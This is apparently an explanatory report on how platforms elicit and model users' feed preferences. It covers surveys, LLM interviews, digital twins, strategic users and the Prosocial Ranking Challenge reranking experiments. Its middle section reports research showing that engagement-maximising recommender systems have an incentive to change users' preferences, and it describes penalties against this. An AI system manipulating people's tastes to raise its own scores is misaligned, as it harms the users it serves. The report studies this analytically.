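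The categories still matter for a feed because they call for different responses. If a user would choose a science video over a sketch in 75% of the situations in which someone might ask, the user has a weak preference for science, and the platform can reasonably use that probability. If the user has no view about a forgettable clip, collecting more answers won't reveal a preference, so the platform should rank the clip based on behaviour or to add variety.

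A constructed preference can still be worth following. Suppose a survey makes someone consider for the first time whether they want so much war coverage. They decide they want less, and still think so a month later. The question helped create the preference, but the person now endorses it. An answer deserves less weight if it changes with the wording of the question or the day it is asked.

A survey answer is better understood as a judgement made under particular conditions than as the truth about what someone wants. The company chooses those conditions, including when it asks, how it words the question and what the user sees beside it. If users approve of a video at night but regret it the next morning, the company also chooses which judgement to count.

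### Asking now, asking later or holding an interview

The three main ways to ask involve different compromises.

| | Immediate rating | Rating some days later | Interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Seconds per post | Seconds per post, plus the trouble of showing it again | Minutes or hours per person, but one answer can cover many posts |
| Main noise | Mood, haste, half-attention | Forgetting, and whatever has happened since | The interviewer's suggestions, and gaps between general wishes and real posts |
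| Closeness to endorsement | Weak if the user is still scrolling | Strongest for a particular post | Strong for general aims, weaker for a particular post |

Language models have made interviews much cheaper. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) start from an "articulation gap", where people want a custom feed but don't foresee the choices involved. Someone may ask for "funny posts" without considering how much sarcasm they want. The researchers use a language model to interview people, first about the feed's purpose, then about which topics belong in it, and finally about which features make a post useful or unwelcome.

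In an experiment, 400 people each wrote a description of the feed they wanted. Half then had the interview, while the others received similar instructions and revised their descriptions alone. The system built feeds from real Bluesky posts. Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the new feed to the one from their first description, 29% preferred the old one and 23% were neutral. In the other group, preferences split almost evenly, which suggests that the interview questions helped, not just the extra time. People whose first description had left out their more specific or unusual wishes showed the strongest preference for the new feed.

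The interviewer also offers examples and directions, so it may prompt some of the wishes it records. Popowski and colleagues acknowledge that people may explore as they answer instead of reporting a settled need. Participants' ratings of the resulting feeds are good evidence that the interview was useful, but ratings given soon afterward can't show whether people would still want those feeds a month later.

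A platform can combine the methods by collecting many immediate ratings and re-asking a small sample later. Suppose users later confirm 90% of their positive immediate ratings of repair videos but only 40% of those for angry political clips, and that 10% of negative ratings turn positive for both. Then

P(endorsed later) = P(positive now) × share confirmed + P(negative now) × 0.1

In an invented example, an angry clip has an 80% chance of a positive immediate rating but only a 34% chance of later endorsement, while a repair video has a 60% chance of a positive immediate rating and a 58% chance of later endorsement. Ranking by later endorsement puts the repair video ahead of the clip. Estimating the real percentages would take far fewer delayed ratings than training a whole model on such ratings.

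### Can a language model answer for the user?

In this research, a digital twin is a language model that imitates a particular person. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) presents answers from over 2,000 people to more than 500 questions, and reports that twins built from them predicted held-out answers 87% as accurately as people's own retest answers did. Comparing twins with retests is a sensible way to account for the limit that people's inconsistency puts on accuracy, but the study did not also compare them with simpler models, and the test questions came from well-known studies that the language model may have seen in training.

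Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, including whether they would share a particular article. They defined accuracy as 1 minus the average difference between twin and person, expressed as a fraction of the scale's range. They also measured how well the twins captured differences between people.

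| What the predictions used | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| A model with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| The person's answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

An accuracy of 75% is less impressive beside the first two rows. If people used every answer on a seven-point scale equally often, always guessing 4 would score 0.71. Compared with using the demographic facts, asking each person more than two hours of questions improved the correlation but raised accuracy by 0.002, which was not statistically significant.

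The low correlation compares people on one question at a time, but a feed has to order many posts for one person. General knowledge of what people like helps with that. An earlier study of twins built from two-hour interviews reported much higher correlations, partly because it compared questions within each person. For a feed, the fair test is whether a twin orders posts better than a simple average of everyone's ratings.

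A twin might at least reduce the number of people a company has to survey. By standard statistics, if a twin's predictions correlate with real answers at r, they can cut the number of answers needed to estimate an average by up to r². A correlation of 0.2 saves at most 4%, or 40 answers in 1,000, while a correlation of 0.5 saves at most 250. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), which reanalyses the Twin-2K data and adds a political test with six models, concludes that a twin must predict enough of the variation in answers to justify its cost, including the cost of any human answers used to choose it.

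Predictions improve when the personal information is closer to the task. *Whose Values?* (2025) tested how well models predict which basic values an individual sees in a social media post. An ordinary GPT model's predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.165, below the 0.201 correlation between two people's ratings. A version trained on labels that most people agreed on reached 0.294. Adding a small personal model that learned from the individual's own ratings of other posts gave the best result, 0.334. This suggests that a few ratings of posts may be more useful than hundreds of answers about personality. However, the task was to recognise values, and a person can see ambition in a post without wanting to read it.

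A model may also infer a rating from what a person writes. In *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026), a model read fans' comments about an event and predicted their overall rating, agreeing with the real one 67% of the time. When the researchers repeated the procedure, two runs gave exactly the same score in 87% of cases. This consistency doesn't show that the predictions are accurate, because the model can make the same mistake every time.

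Language models have their own biases when they rank posts. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026) reports that models from several companies favor news and social issues, longer posts and more negative, opinionated language, and tend to pass over conversational posts. With a neutral instruction, the share of news and social concern was 27.6 percentage points higher among the posts they picked than among those they rejected. As its title indicates, the paper links these biases to unequal treatment of demographic groups. The bias against conversational posts would plausibly disadvantage people who mostly use social media to chat.

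Peng and colleagues list stereotyping, representation bias and ideological bias among the ways twins distort people's answers. Their twins were no more accurate than models that knew only demographic facts, so the twins may rely mainly on what is typical of a group. If so, twins would work worst for people whose tastes are unusual for their age, party or religion. An average accuracy figure would not show this, even though these people should benefit most from a personal model.

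### Tests to pass before ranking

These findings suggest several checks on a preference model, whether it is a simple regression or a language model.

1. **Meaning.** Interview people in each main language about how they understand the question, and compare the answers with those to related questions. Check the published statistics too. Bakhshi and colleagues' preprint gives a correlation of 0.63 with "worth your time", but a 95% interval of 0.71 to 0.75, so at least one of those numbers must be wrong.
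2. **Repeatability.** Re-ask a random sample after a day and after a month, with some questions reworded, and report the model's performance against the resulting ceiling.
3. **Baselines.** Compare the model with each post's average rating, the user's usual rating, demographic facts and the existing predictions of engagement. Use people and posts that played no part in training.
4. **Ordering within a feed.** Measure whether the model puts one person's posts in the right order, separately for subjects such as politics and pets. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested their value rankings on participants' own feeds because a prepared set of posts may contain a different mix of values, and because users may miss the subtext of unfamiliar posts.
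5. **Groups.** Report errors for different languages, ages and political views, and for people whose answers are unusual for their group. A model that fails for one group should have less weight in that group's feeds.
6. **Later judgement.** Compare the predictions with ratings that users give some days afterwards. A model that predicts immediate answers well but later ones badly can still rank posts, but the company should not describe its choices as what users would endorse.

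## What if the feed changes what people want, or people game it?

A preference model could pass all of these tests and still make the feed look better than it is, because the feed may have shaped the preferences the model predicts. Suppose a user rates celebrity gossip 2 out of 5 in January. The feed keeps showing it, the user becomes familiar with the celebrities, and by June the rating is 4. The company's satisfaction figures rise, and an interview confirms that the user sincerely enjoys the gossip. But the company can't tell from the June answers whether the feed revealed a taste the user already had or created a new one.

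Surveys can break the loop in which a system mistakes a click on the only thing it offered for an interest, but not one in which the system changes the person's tastes and then learns from them. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue that systems trained to maximise long-term engagement have an incentive to change users' preferences, because some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. For example, a platform may have more content that suits them. The same incentive would exist if the company replaced engagement with predicted survey answers, even if nobody there intended to change users' preferences.

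### Evidence that a feed's effects last

In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). The sample was nearly 5,000 people, according to Bocconi University. The researchers found that people who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important. Moving in the other direction had almost no effect on opinions. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost (2026) that the team had not expected this asymmetry.

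The likely explanation is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and Gauthier and colleagues found that people kept following them after it was turned off. This matters for any feed that relies on what users ask for, because following an account is a user control, and the algorithm's influence persisted through those explicit choices.

This is good evidence of lasting influence, but weaker evidence that tastes changed. Some users may always have liked this kind of account and just not known about these ones. The finding also concerns opinions and follows, so it does not show that people gave higher ratings to what the feed had taught them to like.

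Simulations show that effect more directly, but with artificial users. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 language models playing film viewers received recommendations only for action and horror films. They then tended to rate those genres higher, particularly after more than 20 pages of recommendations. The models may have reproduced claims about familiarity from their training texts, and the researchers call for more validation. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) notes that live experiments are realistic but short, while simulations can explore hypothetical situations but depend on their assumptions.

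### Whose ratings should count?

Even perfect knowledge of how a feed changes people would not settle which feed is better. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, make this point by extending a standard model of decisions, the Markov decision process. In the standard model, a system repeatedly takes an action, the action may change the situation, and a fixed reward function scores the result. In their version, the score of each step is

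R_θ(s, a, s′)

where s is the situation before the action a, s′ is the situation after it, and θ is the person's "cognitive state", including preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change θ as well as s, so the designer has to decide which θ should score each step. If no course of action is best according to every θ the person could reach, the researchers call the problem normatively ambiguous.

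In this example, a steady feed leaves a user's tastes alone, and a shaping feed changes them after one day. The earlier self is the user before the change, and the later self is the user after it. The daily ratings below are invented.

| | Earlier self | Later self |
|---|---|---|
| Steady feed | 6 | 3 |
| Shaping feed | 4 | 9 |
| No feed | 5 | 5 |

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards. Assuming that the user's tastes would have stayed the same without any feed, the standards choose as follows.

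| Standard | Whose ratings count | Steady feed | Shaping feed | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | The self at the start | 6 | 4 | Steady |
| Final | The self at the end | 6 | 9 | Shaping |
| Real-time | The self on each day, added up over 30 days | 180 | 265 | Shaping |
| Myopic | The current self, for the next day only | 6 | 4 | Steady |
| Natural shifts | The selves the user would have had without the feed | 6 | 4 | Steady |
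| Constrained real-time | As real-time, but the feed may not alter how tastes develop | 180 | Not allowed | Steady |
| Privileged | One self that the designer considers correct | 6 or 3 | 4 or 9 | Depends on the self |
| ParetoUD | Every self, each of which must find the feed at least as good as no feed | Later self objects | Earlier self objects | No feed |

None of these standards is safe in every case. The final and real-time standards both fail for Bob, who never wants to see conspiracy theories but would always want them if he came to believe them. The final standard favours converting him because it ignores his earlier objections. Under the real-time standard, the first exposure scores −100 and each later one scores 100, so converting him gives a positive total by the third step. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple model in which a person has two possible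 selves and can't change back. If the changed self's average rating can exceed the best average available without the change, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change. In the table's example, two days are enough, since the shaping feed scores 13 and the steady one 12.

This complicates the use of ratings collected some days later, which are otherwise the closest thing to an endorsement. The feed has already had time to influence the person giving them, so they resemble the final standard.

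Relying on the initial self avoids this problem but can trap people. If Bob already believes conspiracy theories when the system first learns his preferences, a system following the initial standard would keep showing them to him and steer him back if he changed his mind. Following someone's initial wishes can also harm them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. By the initial standard, the system should push him into poetry and keep him there.

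Derek is a counterexample to the natural-shifts standard too, since without the system he would have kept wanting to be a poet. The standard also depends on a guess about what would have happened otherwise. In the feed example, a system following the standard would choose the shaping feed if the user had more than a one in four chance of becoming the later self anyway.

The constrained standard rules out welcome influence as well as unwelcome influence, so a feed could not lead someone to enjoy chess. In most of the researchers' examples, the only thing it permits is doing nothing. The myopic standard fails on clickbait, which wins the next click but loses the user's trust later. A privileged standard requires someone to decide which self is right. Even if they choose well, serving that self can turn the person into someone else, as with Derek.

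ParetoUD, the researchers' own proposal, allows only options that every reachable self finds at least as good as having no system. From those, it picks one that cannot be improved for any self without making another worse off. Its weakness is that strong disagreement between selves rules out every option. If the later self rated the steady feed 5 instead of 3, that feed would pass. When nothing passes, Carroll and colleagues suggest asking whether anyone should build the system at all.

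They also point out that the ratings above would fit both a feed that draws someone into a conspiracy theory and one that helps a reluctant listener come to love opera. Most people would judge the two differently, so ratings alone cannot identify the right standard. These thought experiments show that each standard can fail, but not how often it would fail with real feeds.

### Penalising a shift before launch

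As a practical compromise, the 2022 paper proposes that a company train a model on past records of what users saw and chose, to estimate how their preferences developed. The company would then use the model to simulate how the same users' preferences would develop under a new ranking system before releasing it.

To flag suspicious changes, Carroll and colleagues compare the result with two "safe" baselines: the user's initial preferences, and the preferences the user would have developed under random recommendations, which stand in for having no recommender at all. The system is then trained to maximise

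Value = E(current) + ν₁ × E(initial) + ν₂ × E(natural)

where each E is the value of the chosen items according to one set of preferences, and ν₁ and ν₂ are weights. A system that makes users love something their earlier selves would have disliked scores well on the first term but badly on the second.

The table shows results for simulated users, with equal weights on the three terms in the last row.

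| What the system maximised | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-step engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement with both safeguards | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The safeguards worked, but engagement fell by 30% compared with the unrestricted long-term system, a larger drop than the "slight" one the researchers describe. These runs also assumed perfect knowledge of how preferences change. When the researchers used a learned model to evaluate the systems instead, the safer system still ranked higher, but the model overestimated the unrestricted system's total as 8.91 when it was actually 6.33. They had also designed the simulation to reward manipulation. The experiment therefore shows that the method can work in simulation, but it doesn't show that real feeds manipulate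 people or that the method would stop them.

A company could test for a shift in real users more simply by randomly assigning people to the old feed or a new one for three months, then asking both groups to rate the same mixture of posts from the two feeds. If the new feed's users rated its posts higher than the other group did, that would show the new feed had changed their judgement. The company would still have to decide whether the change was welcome.

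### Users who act for effect

People also try to change the feed. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) gives a theoretical model of users who sometimes ignore recommendations to protect their existing tastes. Perhaps more often, people just want better recommendations. Suppose a cat video is worth 2 points to a user. The user believes that watching it will fill the next ten places in the feed with cat videos worth 0.5 points each, instead of varied posts worth 1 point each. Watching gives 2 + (10 × 0.5) = 7 points and skipping gives 10, so the user skips a video they would have enjoyed, and the platform records a dislike of cats.

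*User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) models this as a repeated game. The platform commits to an algorithm, the user chooses how to respond, and the platform updates its beliefs about the user after every response. The paper finds that strategic behaviour can help the platform in the short term by providing cues it would otherwise miss, if the platform's interests are close enough to the user's. But data collected under one algorithm then become a poor guide to behaviour under another. If the platform above stopped overreacting to single views, the user would start watching cat videos again, and the old data would no longer predict what they watch.

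The clearest behavioural evidence comes from a laboratory experiment in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024), which recruited 750 people to use a custom music player and analysed data from 657 of them. The player chose songs at random for everyone, so only the instructions differed. Half the participants expected personal recommendations at the end. Before the second of two five-minute sessions, some learned that the algorithm would pay more attention to likes and dislikes, others learned that it would pay more attention to listening time, and the rest received no such information.

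People who were told about likes and dislikes used those buttons on an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 for those told about listening time. Expecting recommendations raised the average by 3.6 songs and also led people to skip more songs within five seconds. People told about listening time pressed the buttons less than people given no information, even though their instructions never mentioned the buttons, so simple obedience doesn't fully explain the results. However, the instructions had about the same effect whether or not people expected recommendations. If people were responding only to improve their own recommendations, the effect should have been stronger among those who expected some.

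About 47% of participants also described acting strategically on real platforms. One had liked a song they hated in order to get more punk music, and others used private browsing or separate accounts to keep their recommendations clean. The percentage is rough, because ChatGPT classified the answers in ten sessions and the results varied widely between them. The question also included examples of strategic behaviour.

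Users can use the same tactic when they answer surveys. Someone who enjoyed a video about a plane crash might say it wasn't worth their time, to avoid being shown more like it. That answer makes sense as a request about future posts, but a model that treats it as a judgement of the video will learn the wrong thing. Hiding which signals count may not stop this for long. If a platform switches from likes to viewing time because fewer people manipulate viewing time, Cen and colleagues expect users to find out and change how they scroll.

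They recommend algorithms that make the tactic unnecessary, and call an algorithm κ-trustworthy if it gives users no reason to act strategically and guarantees them an average benefit of at least κ. Offering several algorithms, or a way to give feedback directly, could help. With the written controls described earlier, for example, the music listener could ask for punk without pretending to like the song. So far, it is only a theoretical prediction that such controls make people's other behaviour more sincere.

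### Reports and blocks as weapons

A user who misleads the system about their tastes mostly affects their own feed. Reports and blocks can also affect what others see, so organised groups have a reason to use them against opponents. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Burrell, Kahn and others, which found Twitter users reporting posts or accounts to benefit themselves or a cause. Some platforms respond by capping or normalising these signals, or by giving each user a trust score that helps determine whether a report lowers a post's ranking immediately or goes to a human reviewer.

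Each defence can hurt honest users. A cap on reports limits a person who reports every opponent, but it also limits someone who receives abuse from 200 accounts in a week. Trust scores give newcomers little influence and penalise people whose valid reports moderators wrongly reject. A patient group could also earn high scores by accurately reporting spam, then use them to attack its target. Human review is harder to fool, but it is slow and expensive.

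Counting complaints only when they come from varied kinds of users makes it harder for one faction to game the ranking. Facebook found that diverse negative reactions, added up for each account, helped to identify low-quality content. But this rule can leave small groups unprotected, because other users may never complain about abuse that only those groups recognise.

Random surveys offer a different protection, because a group cannot choose when to answer. Suppose 100,000 people see a post, including 1,000 members of a hostile group. If all 1,000 members report it and only 50 other people do, the group accounts for 95% of reports. If the platform instead surveys a random 0.5% of viewers, about 5 of the 500 surveys, or 1%, will go to members of the group.

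But most people ignore surveys. If group members always answer and only 2% of other viewers do, the platform gets about 5 hostile answers and 10 others, so 1% of the audience supplies a third of the answers. Correcting for response rates, as TikTok does, would bring the group's share back to 1% if the platform estimated those rates correctly. Random sampling is also slow to detect rare harms. With 15 answers for every 100,000 views, a threat seen by 300 people would probably get no answers, whereas a single report could draw attention to it.

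### Creators who court the survey

Creators already adapt to whatever brings them an audience. In 2019 Facebook found that people outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular pages and groups for African Americans, Christians and Native Americans. They mainly copied material that had already drawn high engagement. Creators would probably make similar efforts to win good survey scores, although this is an inference from how they have treated engagement.

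Random sampling protects against this less well, because creators can imitate whatever the preference model scores highly without influencing who answers. Suppose 80% of viewers approve of videos with step-by-step captions, most of which are useful tutorials. The model learns to favour captions, so gossip channels add captions to videos that only 40% of viewers approve of. Once half of the captioned videos are gossip, real approval of captioned videos is 60%, but the model still predicts 80%.

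New surveys would reveal the error, and retraining would correct it until creators found another feature to copy. The company therefore has to keep paying for surveys, and its ranking is least accurate just after a new trick spreads. Some creators would also raise their actual survey scores without making their videos more useful, perhaps by ending each one with a clip of a puppy being rescued. Retraining wouldn't correct that, because viewers really would rate those videos higher.

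Limiting the reward can weaken the incentive to game the ranking. Bakhshi and colleagues gave every video above their upper cut-off the same bonus, so a creator would gain nothing by pushing a predicted score further beyond it, but an exceptional video gets no extra credit either. A company can also keep its questions and weights secret, which makes the model harder to imitate. But secrecy also prevents honest creators from learning what users value and outsiders from checking what the company rewards.

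## What happened when feeds were reranked for social goals?

Researchers outside a platform can't change its ranking function, but they can change what appears in a person's browser with that person's permission. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, Stray and colleagues did this for 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a computer around the 2024 US presidential election. On average, the new feeds slightly reduced affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. They also slightly worsened the experiences people reported. Because researchers rather than users chose the goals, the experiment tested whether reranking can improve relations between groups, not whether it gave people more of the posts they said they wanted.

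### Five new feeds

The organisers ran a contest with $60,000 in prizes. According to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Frequently Asked Questions*, expert judges looked for scientific merit, technical quality and desirability, meaning that the change should improve on current designs. Three entries went into the experiment. The organisers added two algorithms built on Perspective, a set of text classifiers from Google's Jigsaw unit. Jigsaw paid part of the cost of testing these two algorithms.

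- *Uprank Bridging* moved up posts and comments that scored well for reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* did the same but also moved down insults, threats, fearmongering, stereotyping and moral outrage.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of a user's posts with ones that defied expectations, such as news that Texas produces more solar energy than California.
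- *Diverse Approval* replaced posts about political and social issues with ones that a language model expected both an average Republican and an average Democrat to find valuable, interesting and engaging.
- *Add News* inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets of varied politics, matched to topics already in the user's feed, up to 15% of the posts they saw each day.

Despite its name, *Uprank Bridging* assessed only a post's wording, not whether opposing groups approved of it. *Diverse Approval* was closer to bridging as Weyl and colleagues use the term, but a language model estimated the approval, and the team did not systematically validate its estimates.

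The second Perspective algorithm used the formula

Score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

where each term is an average of several classifiers, and "persuasion" covers tactics such as fearmongering and scapegoating. Suppose a well-argued but scornful post about tax scores 0.6 for bridging and 0.5 for each of the others, while a friendly note about a neighbour's dog scores 0.3, 0 and 0. *Uprank Bridging* puts the tax post first. With the penalties, the tax post drops to 0.1 and the dog wins.

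When a participant opened a feed, the extension sent the first batch of posts, usually about 50, to the researchers' server, which returned them in a new order after a fixed half second. The extension also sent the control group's posts to the server, which returned them unchanged after the same delay, so a slower feed could not explain any difference between the groups. Everyone kept the platform's normal feed for at least two weeks after signing up. The Perspective algorithms started on September 6 and the other three in October, so people in those three groups had used their new feeds for only about three months by the final survey in January.

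### What changed

The polarization index combined two questions, which asked how warmly people felt towards each party's voters on a scale from 0 to 100 and how comfortable they were having friends from each party. The researchers compared each group's change over time with the change in the control group. If the gap in warmth had grown by 3 points in the control group and 1.5 points in the others, they would report an effect of −1.5, even though every group had become more polarized.

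Across all five algorithms, the index fell by 0.027 SD relative to the control group. The gap in warmth alone narrowed by 1.5 points, from an average of about 40. Stray and colleagues note that this gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so the change would offset roughly two and a half years of growth. General trust in other people also rose by 1.7 points out of 100. The team detected no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy between the parties or support for partisan violence.

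The researchers measured experience by asking people whether, on each platform in the past two weeks, they had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, seen something that affected them negatively, or seen content they considered bad for the world. The index of their answers fell by 0.038 SD. Bold in the table marks statistically significant results at the 5% level.

| | Polarization (SD) | Experience (SD) | Facebook (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) | Reddit (minutes a day) |
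|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Uprank Bridging* | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* | **−0.042** | −0.016 | **−0.37** | **+0.48** | **−0.22** |
| *Challenging Stereotypes* | −0.020 | **−0.064** | **−0.46** | **+0.36** | −0.14 |
| *Diverse Approval* | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | **−0.51** | +0.01 |
| *Add News* | **−0.044** | **−0.068** | **−0.38** | +0.19 | −0.04 |
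| Pooled, as reported | **−0.027** | **−0.038** | **−0.37** | **+0.32** | **−0.20** |

*Add News* and *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* produced about two thirds of the fall in polarization. *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes* produced most of the decline in experience. *Add News* was designed to inform people, but it lowered polarization without any detectable gain in news knowledge, so greater knowledge of current events probably isn't what made people less hostile.

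The changes in time spent are small in minutes but more substantial as a share of the time people usually spend. Participants averaged about six minutes a day on Facebook, three on X and two on Reddit, so an extra 0.32 minutes on X is a rise of about 11%. Stray and colleagues conclude that X's own algorithm does not keep people on the site for as long as it could.

That conclusion needs some caution. The paper's pooled times match those for the two Perspective algorithms alone almost to the third decimal, which suggests they don't cover all five algorithms. A simple average of the five results gives −0.29 minutes on Facebook, +0.13 on X and −0.12 on Reddit, which would make the rise on X less than half as large as reported. The extension also recorded only computer use, so someone who moved some reading from a phone to a laptop would appear to be spending more time on X.

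The team announced its results under the title *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*. The best support for this claim comes from *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic*, which left total time across the three platforms almost unchanged (−0.06 minutes a day) and had no detectable effect on experience. The experiment's registration, *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024), named total time across all three platforms as a primary outcome. Pooled across the whole experiment, that time fell by 0.19 minutes (11 seconds) a day, which was not significant at the 5% level.

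### How reliable are effects this small?

The evidence for a worse experience is stronger than the evidence for lower polarization. The team had registered ten primary outcomes, and the more outcomes researchers test, the more likely one is to look significant by luck. A strict correction for ten tests lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005. Based on the published margins of error, chance alone would produce a result at least this large with a probability of about 0.02 for polarization and 0.002 for experience, so only the decline in experience would pass. The 1.5-point change in warmth is even less certain, because its 95% interval runs from a fall of 3.0 points to a rise of 0.1.

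Four of the five algorithms were designed to reduce polarization, and the estimated effects of all five are in that direction. This agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems because all five were compared with the same control group, so an unusual control group would shift every estimate in the same direction.

Pooling the five algorithms answers the question the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team registered, which was whether informed researchers can reduce polarization by changing feeds. But no platform would run their average, and the experiment was too small to show which one is best. If every algorithm lowered polarization by 0.027 SD, each would have had only about a one in three chance of producing a significant result. One or two of the five would then reach significance, which is about what happened. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.03 SD would take nearly three times as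 many people in each group, but the team had planned for effects of 0.1 SD.

Recruiting more people would have been difficult, as the team had approached over 250,000 people and spent more than $400,000, most of it on recruitment. According to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Experiment Launched! Project Midpoint Update*, each participant was to receive $10 for keeping the extension for five or six months. Of the 17,095 people who installed it, 9,386 kept it for a week and completed a survey, and about half of those answered at least one later survey. Only 3,739 people answered the last survey.

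People who dropped out in the first two weeks can't have biased the comparison between groups, because nobody's feed had changed yet, but those who left later could have. Stray and colleagues found similar dropout rates in every group and no sign that dropouts differed in the characteristics the researchers had measured. People could still have left different groups for different reasons. If *Add News* drove away people who despise the mainstream press while the control group lost people who were busy, the remaining groups would no longer be comparable.

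About half of the fall in polarization came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, and the rest from feeling warmer towards the other. Neither change was significant on its own. Polarization scores would fall if everyone liked their own party less, but few people would call that better relations. Among participants who had not used X at all beforehand, the estimated fall was only 0.015 SD and not distinguishable from zero. The effect may have come mostly through X, or this result may be due to chance.

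The experiment may also understate what a platform could do. The extension did not work on phones, where most people mainly use social media. Stray and colleagues add that calmer users might share calmer posts with their friends, and that politicians and journalists might change their tone if platforms rewarded them for it. This is plausible, but creators could also learn to imitate compassion and curiosity, as they have imitated other things that attract an audience. An experiment on scattered volunteers cannot measure any of these reactions.

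### From a test feed to X

Earlier laboratory studies had found much larger effects. In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023), Jia, Lam and colleagues scored posts on eight antidemocratic attitudes drawn from social science. Four of them concern relations with the other side: partisan animosity, social distrust, social distance (keeping away from the other party's supporters) and opposition to bipartisanship. Another three are support for political violence against opponents, for breaking democratic rules and for candidates who would do so. The last is letting party loyalty bias one's judgement of political facts. According to Stanford HAI's *Building a Social Media Algorithm That Actually Promotes Societal Values* (2024), they built a mock feed of 60 posts and showed 1,380 people one of seven versions.

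Moving the worst posts down lowered partisan animosity by 0.25 SD, and replacing them lowered it by 0.20 SD, both compared with an engagement-based version. Participants found the versions equally engaging. Putting warnings on posts backfired among conservatives, who worried about free speech. Reordering a feed may provoke less resistance than adding warnings partly because people don't notice it, which makes it more effective but also harder to object to.

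An effect of 0.25 SD is about nine times the pooled result of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. A mock feed produces the largest effect because people see the posts in one sitting and report their feelings straight away. In daily life, many other things also affect how people feel, such as family news and conversations at work.

Jigsaw's classifiers had also performed well in a mock-up. Saltz, Jalan and Acosta (2024), in *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity*, showed 460 news readers different selections of ten comments on the same articles. Under a political article, readers found constructive or curious comments more trustworthy and interesting than the newspaper's own selection, but were no more likely to say they would come back. The study did not measure readers' feelings towards the other party. *Uprank Bridging* later used similar classifiers on real feeds and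 had no detectable effect on those feelings. The Prosocial Design Network's *Upranking Civility* rates the evidence for this kind of ranking as "emergent".

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024; final version in *Science*, 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues applied the eight attitudes from the mock feed to real feeds on X. In summer 2024, an extension sent participants' For You posts to a language model, which counted how many of the eight attitudes each political post expressed. The researchers classified posts with at least four as polarizing. Participants saw their normal feed for three days, and then the researchers ran two experiments in parallel for a week. In one, with 727 people, the extension moved polarizing posts far down the feed. In the other, with 529 people, it added more of them. Each experiment had its own control group.

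| | Fewer polarizing posts | More polarizing posts |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure compared with control | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, day after the experiment | +2.11 points (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 points (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Anger, asked within the feed, out of 100 | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, asked within the feed, out of 100 | −3.7 | +4.4 |

Hiding hostile posts made people warmer and adding them made people colder, so the two experiments support each other. But the margins in brackets are wide, and both nearly reach zero. The effects on anger and sadness had disappeared by the survey after the experiment. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts, but the study was too small to rule out changes that would matter to a company. People who saw fewer polarizing posts liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in their control group, which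 would be a large loss if it were real.

Piccardi and colleagues' 2.1 points measure warmth towards the other party, whereas Stray and colleagues' 1.5 points also include people cooling towards their own. Stray and colleagues describe the two results as similar, but the gap would be wider if both studies used the same measure.

Greater exposure to the reranking could easily explain that. Piccardi and colleagues accepted only people whose feeds were at least 5% political and told them to use X only in the browser, where the extension was active. These participants had X open for an average of 44 minutes a day, though half of them spent less than 20. The average participant in the longer experiment spent about nine minutes a day on the three platforms combined, and often saw an unaltered feed on their phone as well. Piccardi and colleagues also measured feelings the day after their shorter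 study ended, and do not claim to know how long the effects would last.

### Why did Meta's experiments in 2020 find nothing?

Academics working with Meta ran much larger experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 election. They replaced ranking with chronological order, removed reshared posts, showed fewer posts from like-minded sources, and removed political advertisements. Stray and colleagues report that, in the published results, none of these changes had a detectable effect on polarization or other political attitudes. According to We Demain's *Algorithme de X*, people in the chronological test used the platforms less and saw different posts, but their opinions stayed the same.

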